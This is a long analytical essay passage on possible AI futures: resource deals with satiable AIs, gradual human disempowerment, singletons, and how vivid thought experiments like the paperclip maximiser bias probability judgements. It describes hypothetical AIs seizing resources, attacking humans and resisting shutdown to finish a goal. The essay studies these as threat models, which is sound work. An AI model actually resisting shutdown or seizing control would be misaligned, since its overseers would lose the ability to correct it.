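An AI that can be satisfied with limited resources may prefer a deal to a war. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and people offer an AI 100 of them in return for peace. If it fights, it has a 95 per cent chance of taking all 1,000 units and a 5 per cent chance of getting nothing. A maximiser whose utility is linear in resources expects 950 units from fighting, so it fights. An AI that has no use for more than 100 units expects only 95 useful units from fighting, so it accepts the offer.

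The AI must also trust the deal. If there is a 10 per cent chance that people will later switch it off or take back its share, the offer is worth only 90, and the AI fights after all. People who want to trade with AIs have a reason to make their promises credible, for example through contracts that courts will enforce. Some will want to keep the power to correct an AI they no longer trust, which makes credible promises harder to give.

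A mixture of satiable and open-ended goals is less reassuring. An AI that trusts the deal but gets a little extra value from each unit beyond the first hundred will fight if each extra unit is worth more than about 0.6 per cent of one of the first hundred. If a trillion units are at stake, the threshold falls to about one part in 190 billion. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a single open-ended goal among a hundred could be enough to make an AI take everything.

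But a little concern for people could matter just as much. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI valued all of the Sun's output at 1 and human survival at a millionth, it would still leave the Earth its sunlight, because taking it would add less than a billionth. In a debate about whether humans could keep their property among far more capable minds, a commenter argued that an advanced AI society would lose so little by leaving humans in control of the Earth that even a slight risk of causing instability could be reason enough not to seize it.

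Leaving the Earth intact would be a small sacrifice only for an AI that already had access to space. At first, the Earth would contain everything the AI could use, and sparing it might slow the AI's expansion. An AI might also attack people because it feared them or expected them to build a rival. An AI that placed no value on people would not make even a small sacrifice to spare them unless it got something in return.

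People would have something to offer early on, since they own the power stations and chip factories, but their labour might soon be worth very little. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, argues that AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times as much computing power. Hanson hopes that humans could live on the returns from early investments in the new economy if property rights held. They would then depend more on old agreements than on anything they could still produce.

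Soares also expects advanced civilisations to trade when they meet in space, because both sides would have the best possible technology by then and a long war would waste resources they could share. He adds that many aliens might be grudging partners who would kill humans if humans were weaker. His argument applies to equals, so it offers much less comfort to people dealing with an AI on Earth.

### Losing influence without a takeover

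*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a future in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and other institutions because, at each step, relying on AI is cheaper or more effective than relying on people. No AI seizes power, and none needs to be openly hostile. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, even without a sudden breakthrough in AI.

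Ordinary people get much of their influence from being useful. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and employers need workers, who can leave. A government that raised most of its revenue from automated industry and defended itself with machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. A firm or country that kept people in charge on principle might fall behind those that didn't, so people might lose control even if they wanted to keep it.

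People could become richer while this happened. Suppose that human income starts at 90 per cent of the economy and grows by 1 per cent a year, while income that AI systems generate and control starts at 10 per cent and grows by 20 per cent a year. After thirty years, people have about 35 per cent more income, but their share of the total has fallen to about 5 per cent. If AI firms then bid up the price of land and electricity, people's higher income might buy less than it did at the start.

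*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which widespread use of AI puts people out of work and they eventually can't afford what they need to survive. It classes the process as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, meaning that small changes may have little effect for years and then a large one. Since no single system causes the harm, making each AI safer would not be enough. Much of the work of preventing it would be managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs.

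People facing advanced AI are often compared to horses, which tractors replaced on farms. The number of horses in the United States fell by about three-quarters, from about 26.5 million around 1920 to 6.7 million in 2023, which is a drastic decline but not extinction. Unlike horses, people can vote and own the businesses that automate their work. They can also tax automated industry or require human approval of important decisions, provided they act while they still have influence.

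*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is fair, because if millions of people lost their incomes, some industries would lose customers and many voters would want restrictions, either of which could slow AI progress. It is uncertain whether this would happen in time, especially if countries feared falling behind each other. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation, so they do not treat the outcome as inevitable.

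Unlike in the single-objective case, institutions in this future would pursue many different aims, and their products might be extremely varied. Over a longer period, this future could turn into a world of replicators, or one participant could win and become a singleton. People could also become dependent, with pleasant lives but no say in anything important.

### Will one power end up in charge?

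Most versions of the paperclip story need a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. He points to the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international institutions. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection could make a world order easier to enforce. A disaster could also persuade people they need one, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

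A breakthrough could have the same result much faster, if whoever made it used the advantage to stop others from catching up. The size of that advantage depends on the pace of progress. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate, with one three months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is only about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Limits on chips and electricity could keep growth near the slow end of this range, and rivals might steal the leader's methods. Bostrom adds that wider use of cryptography could make central control harder.

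AIs might also form a singleton by agreement. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese superintelligences design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between their countries. If AIs can make binding agreements more easily than people can, a world with several powers might not stay that way.

The Palladium magazine essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that no agent could stay united for long after taking over the world. It observes that people and governments cooperate best when they face outside resistance, and quarrel when it disappears. A singleton would need specialised parts, such as security services, industries and regional centres. Even if these parts shared the same ultimate values, they would compete for resources, and no outside enemy would force them to work together.

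The Palladium essay also argues that a successful value system undermines itself by changing the world it was designed for. Americans have valued liberty since the eighteenth century, but the world has changed so much that they no longer agree on what liberty requires. A superintelligence that transformed the world would face the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers at MIRI spent years looking for a mathematical design that would guarantee stable goals and cooperation between an AI's parts, but did not find one. The essay links this failure to results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

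These are good reasons not to assume that a singleton would be unified, but they don't show that a unified one is impossible. Human officials compete partly because each has a career and a family, whereas copies of one AI might care only about the shared goal. The theorems rule out certain kinds of proof, but an organisation can work well without proving that it always will. Changing conditions also threaten some goals much more than others. An industrial revolution can change what liberty means, because that depends on how people live, but it doesn't change what counts as a paperclip.

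A singleton could also do permanent damage without lasting for ever. One that held together for a century could kill everyone and send out probes before its parts came into conflict. Those parts might then make different things in different places. Palladium's own alternative is not especially comforting, since it predicts an endless struggle among new kinds of mind in a world that may have no place for natural humans.

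Bostrom's definition of a singleton is much broader than the paperclip story requires, and it even covers a world where all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values. Evidence that some singleton will form is therefore only weak evidence for a single AI with an open-ended goal. The absence of a singleton would not guarantee a good future either, since several maximisers could divide the galaxy and leave no place in it for humans.

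### One power and many ways of life

A singleton could preserve variety. Bostrom writes that it need not be monolithic, and could contain an enormous number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligence in this role might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could prevent wars, enforce a few basic rules and leave everything else to the inhabitants. It might also use methods modelled on evolution to increase internal variety, if that helped it achieve its goals.

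A good singleton would also have a practical reason to keep different societies going. When one country adopts a ruinous system today, others can overtake it, people can leave, and reformers can learn from places that do better. A uniform world order has no outside societies to make this possible. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could preserve some of this protection by maintaining a variety of societies within itself.

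Soares is fairly hopeful about humans without superintelligence, as long as groups of pilgrims can always leave a failing society and try something new elsewhere. Without that freedom, he thinks there is a large chance that they would get stuck in a bad system. The right to leave makes a large difference even in a simple model. If each society has a 90 per cent chance of going permanently wrong, so does a world with only one society. With ten independent societies, the chance that all of them fail is only about 35 per cent, and people can leave the failed ones for any that succeed.

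The authority would need rules about what societies may do to their members, and above all whether they may stop anyone leaving. If the rules are too loose, a society could oppress its children or build a weapon that threatens everyone. If they are too strict, the thousand permitted cultures may differ only in their food and music. People would also have to get the authority's goals nearly right at the start and be able to correct its mistakes later.

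Soares thinks that a superintelligence with the right goals might well set up some guardrails and hand many choices back to people. In that case, a single decision-maker with enormous power would produce an outcome at the opposite end of the range from paperclips.

### Different routes to the same loss

Many of these paths could still end almost equally badly. A paperclip maximiser, a war between AIs and an economy that can run without people differ greatly, but each could leave a universe with nobody in it. Someone who cares mainly about whether anyone is there to enjoy the future might reasonably treat all three as the same outcome.

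Lovre's *Why I do not have bimodal prediction on future value* describes a common story in which everyone dies if people fail to align the first superintelligence, and everyone gets something close to utopia if they succeed. This forecast is bimodal, with nearly all the probability in two peaks at opposite ends of the range of value. Lovre rejects it. It leaves out possibilities such as gradual disempowerment and trade with partly satiable AIs.

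Avoiding extinction might not be enough to bring about a future close to the best possible one. Forethought uses the term "easy eutopia" for the view that many kinds of future would be nearly as good as possible without anyone aiming precisely at the best one. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* argues against this view because society could lose most of the possible value in many ways, some of them subtle. MacAskill (2025) develops the case at length in *Better Futures*, partly by treating value as the product of several factors rather than their sum.

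Whether a loss counts as large depends on how one measures value. Forethought defines one future as twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of the first, with extinction in a few hundred years otherwise, is just as good as a guarantee of the second. A pleasant future therefore has only 1 per cent of the best future's value if a guarantee of it is just as good as a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of the best future and a 99 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would refuse that gamble even if the pleasant future used only a tiny part of the available galaxies, which implies that they value it at more than 1 per cent of the best. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives might accept the gamble.

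The claim that most futures are nearly worthless therefore combines a prediction with a moral theory. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the view that futures must be either close to the best or close to worthless. One justification it finds inadequate is that the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others. Futures with divided power are the easiest to place between these extremes. If ten groups each controlled a tenth of the galaxies, and only one used its share as well as possible, the result would have at least a tenth of the best possible value, provided that value added up across galaxies and the other nine groups did no net harm.

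*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that events short of a catastrophe could affect the future for astronomical lengths of time, because the coming century might lock in values, institutions and distributions of power. For example, a rule might fix how the ten groups divide the galaxies. The rule would not affect whether humanity survived, but if it gave the best group half of the galaxies instead of a tenth, it would secure at least half of the possible value.

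## How thought experiments shape intuitions about AI futures

The paperclip universe is one of many possible futures, but far more people have heard of it than of gradual disempowerment or a world government that protects a thousand cultures. Some people who hear the story conclude that a superintelligence would never do anything so stupid, while others find it so vivid that they may come to expect something like it. Neither reaction is good evidence of how likely such a future is.

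### What an imagined case can prove

A thought experiment can refute a claim that something is impossible. If someone says that every highly intelligent being must want worthwhile things, a coherent description of one that wants only paperclips is a counterexample. But an imagined case cannot refute a claim about what actually exists. A story about a black swan, for example, doesn't disprove the claim that no swan is black.

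The description also has to be coherent, and readers can miss a contradiction in a story. A novelist could write about a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, and most readers would follow the plot easily, although Euclid proved that there is no such number. Anyone who thinks a paperclip maximiser is impossible must believe its description contains a similar contradiction, and should try to identify it.

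Thought experiments can't show how often an outcome occurs, because the writer chooses each case for its ending. Estimating frequency requires examples collected without regard to how they turned out. The films that learner drivers watch to practise spotting hazards nearly always contain one, because the makers chose scenes that did. Someone who knew about roads only from these films would overestimate how often hazards occur.

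*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses some writers on AI risk of confusing possibility with likelihood. It describes their arguments as a motte and bailey, meaning that they defend a modest claim but rely on stronger ones that are harder to defend. The modest claim is that great intelligence could in theory go with almost any motive. The claim hardest to defend is that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motives, so AI alignment is extremely unlikely. The criticism is fair against anyone who answers doubts about the second claim by defending the first.

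### Changing one detail at a time

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment that works by provoking a strong reaction rather than by strict proof. He recommended varying each detail of the thought experiment, like turning the knobs on a machine, to see whether the reaction survives. The paperclip case has at least four details worth varying.

A paperclip maximiser could still be dangerous if its goal were less stupid or its output less monotonous. An AI whose goal is to cure cancer still has a reason to seize laboratories and to stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. An AI whose goal is to print every possible novel would fill the universe with books that all differ, and people might still be dead. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian explainer, gives this as the reason for choosing an absurd example. It argues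 that if even such a harmless task can end in disaster, the trouble must come from how people set goals and limits, not from what the goal is. This slightly overstates the point, since some goals give an AI much less reason to expand than others.

Arun also varies the number of agents. He imagines a society of paperclip-making machines with no central controller. One machine spends slightly more energy on copying itself and slightly less on paperclips, while another saves metal by making smaller paperclips. If such machines leave more copies than the rest, paperclip-making eventually dwindles to an inherited habit with no purpose. With a central controller, the society would be more like a single body. Even then, some machines might go rogue, as cancer cells do, and survive wherever removing them took more resources than tolerating them. The familiar ending therefore depends on having one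 agent, or many that stay loyal.

The third detail that can be varied is whether the AI is conscious. If the AI feels delight at each new paperclip, some people will no longer call the future worthless, even if the AI behaves exactly as before. Most will still object to the killing.

Finally, the person telling the story can change where the AI's goal came from. If it came from training, listeners no longer ask who would give such a careless order, but they may ask why training would produce that goal, especially if the AI learned from human writing.

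Changing the AI's goal or making it conscious mainly affects how people feel about the outcome. The number of agents and the training method have much more effect on whether the outcome would happen, so judgements of how likely it is should depend mostly on those two factors.

### Would a superintelligence get bored?

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2050. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, recorded in 2026, Shapira asked a supporter of faster AI progress, who writes as Lumpenspace, how he could know that an AI would not fill the universe with paperclips. Lumpenspace said it was obvious, because paperclips are boring.

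Lumpenspace does not expect a superintelligence to be kind. He puts the chance that no biological humans will remain at perhaps 30 per cent, and he accepts that whatever replaces them may look horrible to us, just as a modern city would terrify an Australopithecus. But he thinks the chance of a universe without value is close to zero.

Lumpenspace argues that goals become more varied as intelligence increases, from a thermostat to an ant, a mouse, a cat and a person. Somewhere around crows or primates, animals also begin to examine and change their goals, which he regards as part of what intelligence is for. He thinks an AI that could defeat humanity would need to understand other minds well, so it would be strange if it could not question its own aims. In his view, a paperclip maximiser would need "godlike" means and "insect-like" ends, a combination evolution has never produced. He also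 expects agents that put everything into becoming more intelligent to beat those that pursue anything else.

Shapira asked Lumpenspace to imagine a program that can find a strategy for any goal, and that someone gives it the goal "paperclips". Shapira asked where the program's boredom would come from if nobody programmed it. Lumpenspace replied that no such agent will exist, because one that can only pursue a fixed goal is not particularly intelligent. Shapira then mentioned Jiro, the sushi chef in a well-known documentary, who seems highly intelligent and wants only to make perfect sushi. Lumpenspace answered that one can't imagine the mathematician John von Neumann wanting to be the world's best sudoku player. Shapira accepted that talent and ambitious goals are somewhat correlated, but did not think a correlation could provide that much safety.

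The animals on Lumpenspace's list show a tendency, but they all share ancestors and evolved to survive and reproduce, so they are not independent examples. The thermostat is the only machine on the list. Chess programs went from weak play to beating world champions without acquiring any goal besides winning, though he could reply that they only had to understand chess. Language models fit his pattern better, since their preferences are quite varied.

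His point about competition may even count against him. If selection favours agents that pursue only more intelligence, those agents have a single final goal, as a paperclip maximiser does. They might fill space with copies of the most efficient computer, and the result would be interesting only if the thoughts inside those computers were. A paperclip maximiser would also seek intelligence, as a means to making paperclips.

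The exercise scientist Mike Israetel raises a similar objection in Shapira's *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*. He finds it absurd that a mind that had read every book and could look at its own settings would be unable to change its desire for paperclips, because it would then have less control over its thinking than a human has. But an agent judges any change by the desires it already has. Most parents would refuse a pill that stopped them from loving their children, and refusing it wouldn't mean they lacked self-control.

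In a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky in February 2004, Keith Henson suggested that an AI might think about what paperclips are for. It might switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers, which do a better job, and finally reconsider whether papers need to be stuck together at all. Someone who wanted tidy papers would reason like this, but an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would not care whether they held any paper.

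Yudkowsky had already replied to this kind of objection in his March 2003 message. He wrote that the goal seems extremely "stupid" to people only because of "our full moral architectures", meaning everything else they care about. Similarly, an activity is boring only to a mind that tires of it. In a December 2004 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky recalled that he had once mistakenly thought superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent.

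His reply convincingly rebuts the idea that intelligence alone would make an AI reject paperclips, but it does not show that real AIs will lack boredom. Language models learn grammar from text without anyone programming it in, and they could pick up something like boredom the same way. More capable models already avoid tedious tasks when they have a choice. Imagining a program with only one goal cannot tell us whether that tendency would persist through further training, because the answer depends on the particular system.

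### Linda and the diplomats

People can also make the opposite mistake and believe a story because it is detailed. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to say which was more probable:

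- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

The second option was the choice of 85 per cent of the students. It cannot be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If five out of a hundred women like Linda work as bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. In general,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that A and B together are more probable than A alone. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of preventing it.

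| Version of the question | People | Made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate them, with the first reading "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose one to bet on, for a prize of $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement, asked of graduate students with training in statistics | 64 | 36% |

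When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. The students had been misled by how well feminism fitted her character.

*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that far fewer people made this error when they had a mild incentive to answer correctly. The error rate also fell sharply when people could discuss the question in groups of two or three, which casts doubt on how much the fallacy matters in real economic decisions. People also do better when they think about how many cases out of a hundred would fit each description.

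An experiment with professional forecasters is closer to the subject of AI. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14 per cent. Others estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. Their average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, although the invasion was an extra condition. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

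The claim that an AI will destroy humanity must be more probable than the claim that a company will order an AI to make paperclips, the AI will resist when people try to switch it off, and it will destroy humanity by turning the Earth into factories. The longer claim may well seem more believable because it has a motive and a sequence of events, but it is less probable because every added detail must also be true. The same applies to hopeful stories. Arun suggests that a paperclip civilisation might contain science, exploration, friendship and perhaps art, and each addition makes the picture richer but less likely to be right in full.

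Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. People tend to overestimate the chance of an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps, and to underestimate the chance of one that could come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose there were thirty kinds of dull future, each with a 1 per cent chance, at most one of which could happen. Each would seem far-fetched, but the chance of a dull future would be 30 per cent. Someone who concentrated on paperclips might therefore overestimate the chance of that future and still underestimate the chance of a dull one.

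### Imagining an event

Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments on this. In the first, before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major end-of-season game, but did not predict more wins. Students who also had to explain the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it.

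Repetition can strengthen the effect, at least for emotional events. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine meeting people they knew in familiar places. The students later imagined each scene either once or four times in a day, and rated its plausibility from 1 to 5.

| Type of scene | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
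| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The small change for neutral scenes could be due to chance. Emotional scenes at first seemed less plausible than neutral ones, but repetition removed the difference. Someone who keeps hearing that an AI might take people apart for their atoms could likewise lose some initial doubt without learning anything new. But the experiment concerned everyday meetings within the next five years, and it does not show whether the first or later ratings were more accurate.

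Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) attributes the difference to how easily people can picture the event. If they struggle to picture it, they may take the difficulty as a sign that it will not happen.

The way a small probability is described can also affect how seriously people take it. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes experiments in which mock jurors considered a murder suspect's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. The results suggested that jurors gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. A one-in-a-million chance of a match may sound negligible until someone points out that about 60 people in a country of 60 million would match. People could respond to AI forecasts in the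 same way, since a 1 per cent chance of disaster may feel different from one disaster among a hundred companies.

Some AI risks are much harder to picture than paperclips. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly. He admitted that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI would end humanity, as Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports. This difficulty may make people less worried than his arguments would justify, or make them return to the one scenario they remember, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

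### Good stories and boring ones

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* describes a "good-story bias". Much of what people hear about the future comes from films and novels, so futures that make good stories may seem more realistic than they are. Few films show humanity going extinct without warning and without a successor. Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, though less fun to watch. Anyone who suspects this bias has reason to think boring futures more likely and dramatic ones less likely.

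He doesn't say by how much, and he describes the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. A prediction isn't likely just because it is boring, since most of the countless boring predictions are false.

It is also hard to say whether the paperclip case makes a good story. A universe of identical objects is a bad setting for a film, so by Bostrom's reasoning people may dismiss the scenario too readily. But the way it comes about is strange, funny and easy to retell, which gives it an advantage over a story in which people slowly lose influence to automated institutions.

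In a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence, Yudkowsky criticised people who begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if these were things that had happened. Writers choose what happens in a film, so it is not even a biased sample of real events. The same is true of paperclips if anyone treats them as evidence. A story can also do harm when people argue against it. Yudkowsky wrote in his December 2004 message that the more people press someone with a question, the more that person's attention shifts to it, even if it is the wrong question. Years of debate about paperclips could have had this effect on both supporters and critics.

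These tendencies do not all push in one direction.

| Tendency | How it could make a dull future seem too likely | How it could make one seem too unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting detailed stories | An order and a motive make one paperclip story convincing | Nobody adds up the many dull futures that have no story |
| Judging by what is easy to picture | Everyone knows what a paperclip looks like | Hardly anyone can picture a galaxy of molecular squiggles |
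| Preferring good stories | The case is odd enough to remember and repeat | A world with no characters left gives a writer nothing to work with |
| Applying human standards | An alien culture might look monotonous only to people | A pointless goal seems too stupid for a clever machine |

Someone who learns about these biases should therefore be less confident, but has no general reason to become either more optimistic or more pessimistic.

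### The paperclip case in 2026

Coxon's resignation prompted a wave of articles about how AI might kill everyone, and many included the paperclip scenario. Gulf News listed it alongside nuclear war and engineered diseases. The Ukrainian website GSMinfo included it among ten scenarios in *10 сценаріїв катастрофи через ШІ*, but warned that these were the best-known ideas, not forecasts. In December, *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026) described the danger of giving a powerful AI a badly worded request, and named the problem after the king whose wish turned everything he touched to gold.

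Most of these popular accounts, including those in Gulf News and TecnoAndroid, blame the instructions. In The Irish Times, Mark O'Connell has the AI working for a stationery company, a detail that is not in Bostrom's 2003 paper. This detail makes the story easier to follow, much as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters.

In *How would AI kill all humans?*, an article for the Singapore-based news channel CNA, a professor lists five scenarios and puts paperclips second. He orders them roughly from vaguest to most precise, and argues that this is also the order from least to most probable. That order is possible, because the precise scenarios are not simply more detailed versions of the vague ones. But precision is a poor reason to think a scenario probable. The first item covers all the methods that no human could foresee, and together these could easily be more likely than any single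 method that someone has thought of.

He objects that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power. A company that wanted to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission, and it would face lawsuits, protesters and public anger, as data centres already do. This is a good reason to doubt any story in which being clever is enough to win. The objection is stronger against an AI that acts openly and needs people's consent than against one that hides its plans or already controls the factories.

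Other critics ask who gains from such stories. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help AI laboratories recruit. O'Connell argues that they also attract investors, since a product that could destroy the world must be powerful enough to make a fortune. If companies benefit from repeating a scenario, how often people hear it is weak evidence of how probable it is, though these incentives don't show that the arguments are wrong.

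O'Connell reads the story as a metaphor for capitalism and finds in it what he calls a poetic truth. To him, the paperclip maximiser stands for an industry that pursues market dominance and treats human lives as raw material. He believes this is already happening, so arguments about the goals of future machines neither support nor weaken his reading.

*Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) argues that people can learn more about their own intuitions and fears than about AI from thought experiments like the paperclip maximiser. That seems right about the story taken alone, since nobody has to examine an AI to tell it. An older criticism, published by the transhumanist think tank IEET, is that the story draws attention to the wrong kind of disaster. Its author thinks the death of a large part of humanity is much more likely than the death of everyone.

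No study appears to have tested whether hearing the paperclip story changes how probable people think such a future is, though the experiments on Linda, elections and imagined meetings make an effect plausible. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group the story, a second group a plain explanation of misaligned AI, and a third an equally vivid story in which people and AIs share the world. Everyone would then estimate the chances of human extinction and of a universe full of one thing. If the paperclip group gave higher estimates only for a universe full of one thing, the story would probably be affecting which disaster people expect rather than how likely they think disaster is.

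### Is the example representative?

These questions can help in judging whether any example of an AI future, hopeful or grim, is typical:

1. What is it supposed to be an example of? A case may be typical of all conceivable minds but not of minds that engineers train on human writing.
2. Would anyone have told the story if it had ended differently?
3. How many separate things have to happen, and how likely is each one once the earlier ones have happened?
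4. In what other ways could the same outcome come about, including ways that would make a poor story?
5. Does the judgement change when someone alters a detail that should not affect the probability, such as how silly the goal sounds?
6. Can someone write an equally detailed story with the opposite ending, and what evidence favours one over the other?
7. Out of a hundred AI systems built in the way the story assumes, how many would behave like this, and what have people observed that supports the number?
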